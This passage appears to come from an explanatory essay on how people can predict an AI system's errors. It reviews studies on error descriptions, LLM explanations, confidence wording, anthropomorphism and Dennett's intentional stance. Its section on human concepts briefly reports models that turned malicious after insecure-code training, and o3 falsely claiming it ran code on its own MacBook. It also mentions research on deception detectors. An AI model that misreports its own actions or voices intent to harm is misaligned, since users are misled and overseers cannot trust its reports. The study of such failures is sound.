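Even the people with accurate lessons scored only 53.4 on the questions they gave the AI. They would have scored close to 100 on the topics they had studied if they had given the AI only the ones it was good at. In MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?*, Mozannar said that people didn't always follow their own rules, and the researchers didn't know why. He also concluded from the overall scores that trained people could simulate the AI's answer as well as if they had seen it. That goes too far, because they answered nearly half of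 the questions themselves.

### Written descriptions of where an AI fails

If people struggle to infer patterns in an AI's errors from examples, developers can describe the patterns for them. Cabrera and colleagues tested short descriptions of an AI's accuracy on particular kinds of input, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw a simulated AI's answers, and a third saw the same answers with the descriptions.

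The AI was right on 19 of 20 general items, but on only 2 of 5 items from one problem group and 1 of 5 from another. In the review task, the problem groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Descriptions appeared only on items in the problem groups. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on 22 of the 30 items, or 73%.

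On reviews and birds, people who had both the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. The difference was not significant on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. Adding descriptions to the AI did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy on any of the three tasks, so the experiment gives only limited evidence that the descriptions themselves helped overall.

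The clearest benefit was with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw the AI's answer without a description did worse on these birds than people who worked alone. Those who also saw the description did about as well as people working alone. People could evidently tell the woodpeckers apart but didn't question the AI's answer without a reason to.

With fake reviews, the descriptions didn't significantly improve accuracy on the problem groups. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what to do when they learned that the AI was probably wrong, but since each review had only two possible labels, they could have reversed its answer. Someone who did this whenever a description appeared, and accepted the AI's answer otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 items right, while participants averaged fewer than 22. Some may have relied on their own impression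 of a review instead of the stated accuracy, even though people find fake reviews hard to spot.

The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or how likely they were to use it again. This kind of help also depends on developers finding the failures first and being able to describe them simply.

### Explanations from language models

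Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to understand than a coloured map. But these explanations don't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether they still help people predict a model's answers. They showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car.

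Participants predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question. Sometimes a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

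Hong and Roth measured predictions of what the model would say, but a person using a chatbot can already see its answer and has to decide whether to believe it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied this decision with questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong.

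The 125 participants were divided equally into five groups. One group saw only the model's answer. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before answering, and a third saw the answer with a summary of the trace, which is what most commercial chatbots show. The fourth saw a separately written case for the answer, and the fifth saw a case both for and against it. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the published results.

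| What people saw | Wrong answers they rejected | Right answers they rejected | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47% | 39% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 45% | 24% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 48% | 35% | 56.2% |
| Case for the answer | 42% | 25% | 58.3% |
| Case for and against | 53% | 32% | 60.4% |

The full trace and the one-sided case mainly made people more willing to accept answers, while the two-sided case helped them reject more wrong answers. But with about 200 judgements per condition, even the largest difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance.

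Palod and colleagues also overstate how much harm the one-sided explanations did. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it. By that definition, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer (47.3%) and lowest among those who saw both sides (40.9%). People who saw traces or one-sided explanations accepted slightly more of the wrong answers, but also many more of the right ones.

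*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a better result for explanations, using questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only its prediction. When the AI was wrong, those shown explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those shown only the prediction. Overall accuracy with explanations was 72.5%, above the AI's 60%.

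The two results may differ because people could check the AI's work more easily on the LSAT than in physics. An LSAT question tests reasoning about a short text, so a reader can follow an explanation and notice a bad step. Someone who can't do advanced physics can't spot errors this way. The LSAT explanations may also have helped people solve the questions without teaching them anything about when the AI fails.

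### Stated confidence

Showing people an AI's confidence scores didn't significantly improve their predictions in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment with cats and horses, just as it hadn't with Vicki. Confidence scores could still be a simpler guide, since a person who sees them doesn't have to work out which tasks are hard for the machine.

In the LSAT study, people who saw the AI's predicted probabilities recovered from its errors more often than people who saw only its prediction (35.0% vs. 27.5%). But they also agreed with fewer of its correct answers (55.0% vs. 62.5%), and their overall accuracy was about the same. The probabilities seem to have made people more sceptical in general without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

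People may find it easier to use confidence when it is expressed in words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that three language models' own confidence was a better guide to whether their answers were right than people's confidence in those answers. The researchers then matched the wording of each explanation to the model's confidence, with more doubtful wording for less certain answers. This brought people's confidence closer to the models' accuracy and made it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers tested this only on responses they had already collected, so they haven't shown how people would react to a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence.

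Even well-chosen wording can't warn people about errors that the model makes with high confidence. For example, some networks labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects with high confidence. A user who trusted that confidence would have been more likely to accept the labels than one who just looked at the pictures.

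## Whether treating a machine as human-like is a legitimate tool

Even with these aids, people have to guess about many of an AI's errors, and they often base their guesses on what they know about people. Whether this is legitimate depends partly on which of three things they are doing, since "anthropomorphism" can mean any of them.

Treating a machine as human-like can mean three things. The first is using human perception to predict the machine's output. A cashier does this when she struggles to make out the lines of a smudged barcode and guesses that the scanner will fail too. Effective anthropomorphism, as Bos and colleagues use the term, is a successful case of this. The second is describing a machine in mental terms, such as saying that the scanner "can't see" the barcode. The third is believing that the machine has a mind. The cashier can make her prediction, and even say that the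 scanner can't see, without believing that it has a mind.

Her method works if scanners tend to fail on the barcodes that people struggle to read, whatever the reason. She doesn't have to think about the scanner. Zhou and Firestone's participants matched AlexNet's labels about as often when they just labelled the pictures as when they tried to guess its labels.

People also seem to separate competence from conscious experience when they judge a chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice, but those who credited it with consciousness were not.

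An AI's description can affect people's predictions about it. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people were less likely to use an AI for everything when the researchers called it "black box" instead of "Morgan".

### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) gave a well-known defence of using mental terms to make predictions. He compared three strategies. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it consists of and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as designed, and so can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

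The third strategy is the intentional stance. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player might predict that a computer won't take her knight because it "knows" that it would then lose its rook. She often can't predict the exact move, but she can narrow down the possibilities. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

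Dennett argues that anyone is free to treat a thing as having beliefs and desires, but that whether this succeeds in predicting its behaviour is an objective fact. It must also yield predictions we couldn't already make. A speaker could say that his lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He would correctly predict that it won't move, but he already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit.

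Freire and colleagues describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature. Dennett himself made the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour the strategy reliably predicts is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". His later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), calls such a thing an intentional system "whatever its innards".

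A user can accept Dennett's standard for predictions without accepting his account of belief. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning "wants" to find the best way to the ground, to explain how to protect a water pump. The advice was useful whether or not either of them thought lightning wanted anything. Even on Dennett's view, nobody has to decide whether a system has a mind before trying the strategy, since its success would settle the question.

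The intentional stance differs from belief projection in that the predictor asks what the system ought to believe given what it has had the chance to learn. For example, a doctor may know that a patient isn't taking the prescribed medication when the electronic record doesn't show it. If she projects her own belief, she expects the classifier to share her judgement, whereas the intentional stance leads her to reason that the classifier "doesn't know" about the medication and may misjudge the patient.

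For most errors, though, the intentional stance is little help. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and relaxes that assumption only when he has reason to. For a classifier that has all the relevant information, this amounts to the baseline of predicting that it is always correct. Dennett also accepts that the strategy gives no clear answer when something malfunctions or when a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs.

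Another argument for treating a machine as human-like is that ordinary users have few other ways to predict its errors. They can't predict a neural network's answers from physics. If they reason from its purpose, which is called the design stance, they know it was meant to label pictures correctly, but not which pictures it will get wrong. This argument supports starting from one's own perception, but only until a user has a record of the system's errors or a developer's description of where it fails.

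### Whether human concepts suit language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so human concepts are more likely to fit them than to fit a barcode scanner. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this argument. It was published on the research blog of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how text continues. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, it has to track what each wants and believes. Marks and colleagues argue that models therefore learn to simulate many kinds of character, and that later training refines one of them, "the Assistant". They compare the model to an author, and say it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel, though it may be a mistake to attribute them to the model.

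Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain why language models trained to write insecure code also began to produce statements about wanting to harm people. They reason that someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious person. When researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect. The blog post compares this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

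These cases suggest that thinking about people can help predict how training will change a chatbot. But researchers came up with many of the explanations after seeing the results, and much of the other evidence comes from Anthropic's work with its own models. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour their account explains. Their intuitive impression is that it did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded the later stages of training.

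Their account is less useful for predicting errors. They acknowledge that language models make mistakes that aren't very human-like, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". They compare these to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C, perhaps because the author didn't know any better. On this view, the model is still trying to portray a competent Assistant but lacks the ability to do it well. If so, a user can predict that a chatbot will try to answer her question correctly, but not whether it will succeed.

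Knowing that AI systems imitate human writing may make a few of their errors easier to foresee, such as claims to human experiences they can't have had. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Someone who thinks of o3 as an honest colleague might believe its claim about the MacBook.

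*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detected emotional content in language models' internal activity equally well before and after the later stages of training. The paper presents this as direct support for the claim that later training draws on what a model has already learned. The finding doesn't show that comparing a model to a person helps anyone predict the model's mistakes.

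*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing predictions. It argues that researchers have lacked a systematic way to check whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do in new circumstances. It finds that the probabilities a model states are relatively good measures of its beliefs, especially in highly capable models. These stated probabilities could help predict a model's choices, but a model can act consistently on a false belief.

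Models may also be less stable than people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers the intentional stance often useful for language models, but warns that a change of context can easily change what a model seems to believe. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the objection that these systems behave too inconsistently to be explained by a coherent set of mental states. A user can usually expect a colleague to hold the same opinion from one day to the next, but she has less reason to expect this of a chatbot if she words the question differently.

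### Failure without warning

A human-like picture of a machine can stop applying without any sign to the user, as with the upside-down chair. Language models can be just as surprising. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed in its reasoning text that this was correct, then answered "No", then reversed itself again. A person who had just worked out the sum would be very unlikely to do that.

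Defenders can reply that every rule of thumb has limits, and that going by one's own perception at least gives warning of some errors, while the obvious alternative, assuming the machine is always right, gives warning of none. This is a fair defence of using perception when there is nothing else to go on. But it doesn't justify being more confident about a picture just because it looks easy, as the altered pictures of tools in Mueller and colleagues' study did.

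### Trust that the evidence doesn't support

Critics also worry that people will trust a machine too much if they think of it as human-like. Freire and colleagues sort 21 concerns about anthropomorphism into five groups. The concerns range from overestimating what AI systems can do to blaming a system for decisions that people made. They describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while taking a reasoning test. Faulty advice made participants' answers less accurate than those of people who had no assistant, but consulting the assistant made participants more confident even when it led them to wrong answers.

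However, Shaw and Nave didn't test whether a human-like presentation caused this. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that few of the studies they reviewed varied how human-like an AI seemed, which makes it hard to know how much a human-like presentation contributes to misplaced trust.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of human-like descriptions by surveying 954 people about eight pairs of invented products. For each pair, participants read one description with human-like language, such as "knows" or "decides", and one without it, assigned to the products at random. Participants said which product they would trust more, which would give its users better results, or both. Overall, they were no more likely to choose the products with human-like descriptions, although the effect seemed to vary with the type of product and the kind of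 language.

This is good evidence against the idea that mental terms always increase trust, but it is limited to first impressions because nobody used the products or saw them make mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did work with an AI, and how the AI was presented affected which tasks they gave it.

The objection applies less to using human perception as a guide. Someone who expects a classifier to fail on a blurred picture because she finds it hard to make out is trusting the classifier less. The risk is that she will trust it too much on pictures she finds easy.

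### Whether the habit holds back better concepts

Researchers may also overlook useful ideas because they think of AI systems as human-like. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common anthropomorphic language is in the abstracts of computer science papers. They counted a sentence as anthropomorphic if a language model gave "he" or "she" a higher probability than "it" as a replacement for a term such as "the system". Among papers that mentioned large language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

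These figures show how researchers write, but not that this wording has held back research. Many researchers probably use words like "learn" as shorthand, which Freire and colleagues accept as long as the writer makes clear what the word does and doesn't imply.

Ibrahim and Cheng make a stronger case with examples. Researchers often test language models with exams written for people, which can miss weaknesses that people don't have. As an alternative, they cite McCoy and colleagues, who start from the task developers train a language model to do, predicting the next word. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected a model's accuracy to depend on how common a task or wording is in its training text, and they found such effects even in o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length.

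Knowing about a model's training text could also help ordinary users predict its errors. Marks and colleagues mention that language models sometimes give bizarre answers to altered versions of well-known riddles. A person might find an altered riddle easier than the original if the change makes the answer obvious. But someone who knows that the original is probably common in the training text could suspect that the model will answer the original instead.

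Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge that comparing models to humans has inspired useful methods, such as having a model write out its reasoning step by step. They recommend that researchers use such comparisons alongside approaches that don't rely on them. The same advice suits a user, who can consider both how hard a question is for people and how unusual its wording is.

### Four tests for a user

A user can judge whether a human-like picture is a good tool for her own purposes by asking four questions about it.

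Someone who predicts a machine's errors by treating it as human-like should check whether their predictions are more accurate than assuming the machine is always correct, or catch enough serious errors to justify the false alarms. They should also compare their predictions with choosing the same number of items at random. If random choices catch as many errors, treating the machine as human-like isn't helping them find errors.

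Dennett notes that nobody should use the design stance, which assumes a thing will work as designed, to predict what an alarm clock will do when it is full of liquid helium. A user who predicts an AI's errors by treating it as human-like needs similar limits, such as relying on this method only for sharp photographs of upright objects.

**Does the picture change with evidence?** Someone who pictures a machine as human-like should write down her predictions before she sees its answers. If she explains every surprise afterwards by saying that the machine "got confused", her explanations are no more useful than saying that a lectern stays still because it believes it is in the best place. She also has to check some of the answers she expected to be right, or she will miss the errors she didn't predict.

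An answer is worth checking if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm the error would do, outweighs the effort of checking it. Her picture is useful only if it helps her identify which answers are worth checking.

### Applying the tests to photographs and mathematics

Suppose a warehouse worker has 1,000 photographs of returned goods to sort, and a classifier would get 90% of them right. She sorts by hand the ones she expects the classifier to get wrong and sends it the rest. Suppose she predicts its errors about as well as Folke and colleagues' participants did for ordinary photographs without any help. They foresaw 27% of the errors and wrongly doubted 3% of the correct answers.

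A tutor gives 1,000 school mathematics problems to a chatbot like the version of ChatGPT that Dreyfuss and Raux tested. The chatbot gets 82% of them right, and its errors are unrelated to how hard people find the problems. The tutor checks its answers to the 200 that people find hardest.

| | Photographs | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors (of 1,000) | 100 | 180 |
| Items set aside or checked | 54 | 200 |
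| Errors among them | 27 | 36 |
| Errors expected among as many random items | 5.4 | 36 |
| Predictions that come true | 90% | 69.2% |
| Always-correct baseline | 90% | 82% |

The worker only equals the baseline, but she catches five times as many errors as she would by setting aside photographs at random. The classifier would have mislabelled half of the photographs she sets aside, so sorting them by hand is worthwhile if an error costs more than twice as much as sorting a photograph. It still mislabels about 8% of the photographs she sends to it, so if an error costs more than about 13 times as much as sorting a photograph, she should sort them all by hand and her judgement no longer helps.

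She might do worse in practice, because Folke and colleagues' participants chose between two labels, one of which was the network's, and this may have made errors easier to foresee. Mueller's contrasts also give her reason to set aside blurred photographs and objects at odd angles, even if she recognises them easily. She could check a random sample of the photographs she sent to the classifier to find out what else she is missing.

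The tutor's method fails the first test because he catches no more errors with it than he would by checking 200 problems at random. It wouldn't become useful however bad an error was, because every answer has the same 18% chance of being wrong. He should check every answer if missing an error is more than about 5.6 times as bad as having to do a check, and none if it is less.

His method might work with another chatbot, as Zhou and colleagues' results for models up to GPT-4 suggest. He would have to test a newer chatbot himself or find someone who had, and testing gets harder as chatbots improve. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, it will make only about five errors on 100 problems, too few to show whether it tends to make them on the hard problems.

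He may have more success using a human-like picture to predict what the chatbot will try to do. If he asks for a hint that doesn't give away the answer, he can reasonably expect it to attempt one, as a helpful teacher would, but the hint may still contain a mistake. In an informal practice session, a pupil might lose a few minutes because of the mistake. If he is using the chatbot to write the answer key for an exam, he should check even the easiest answers, because one error could make every pupil who got that question right lose marks.
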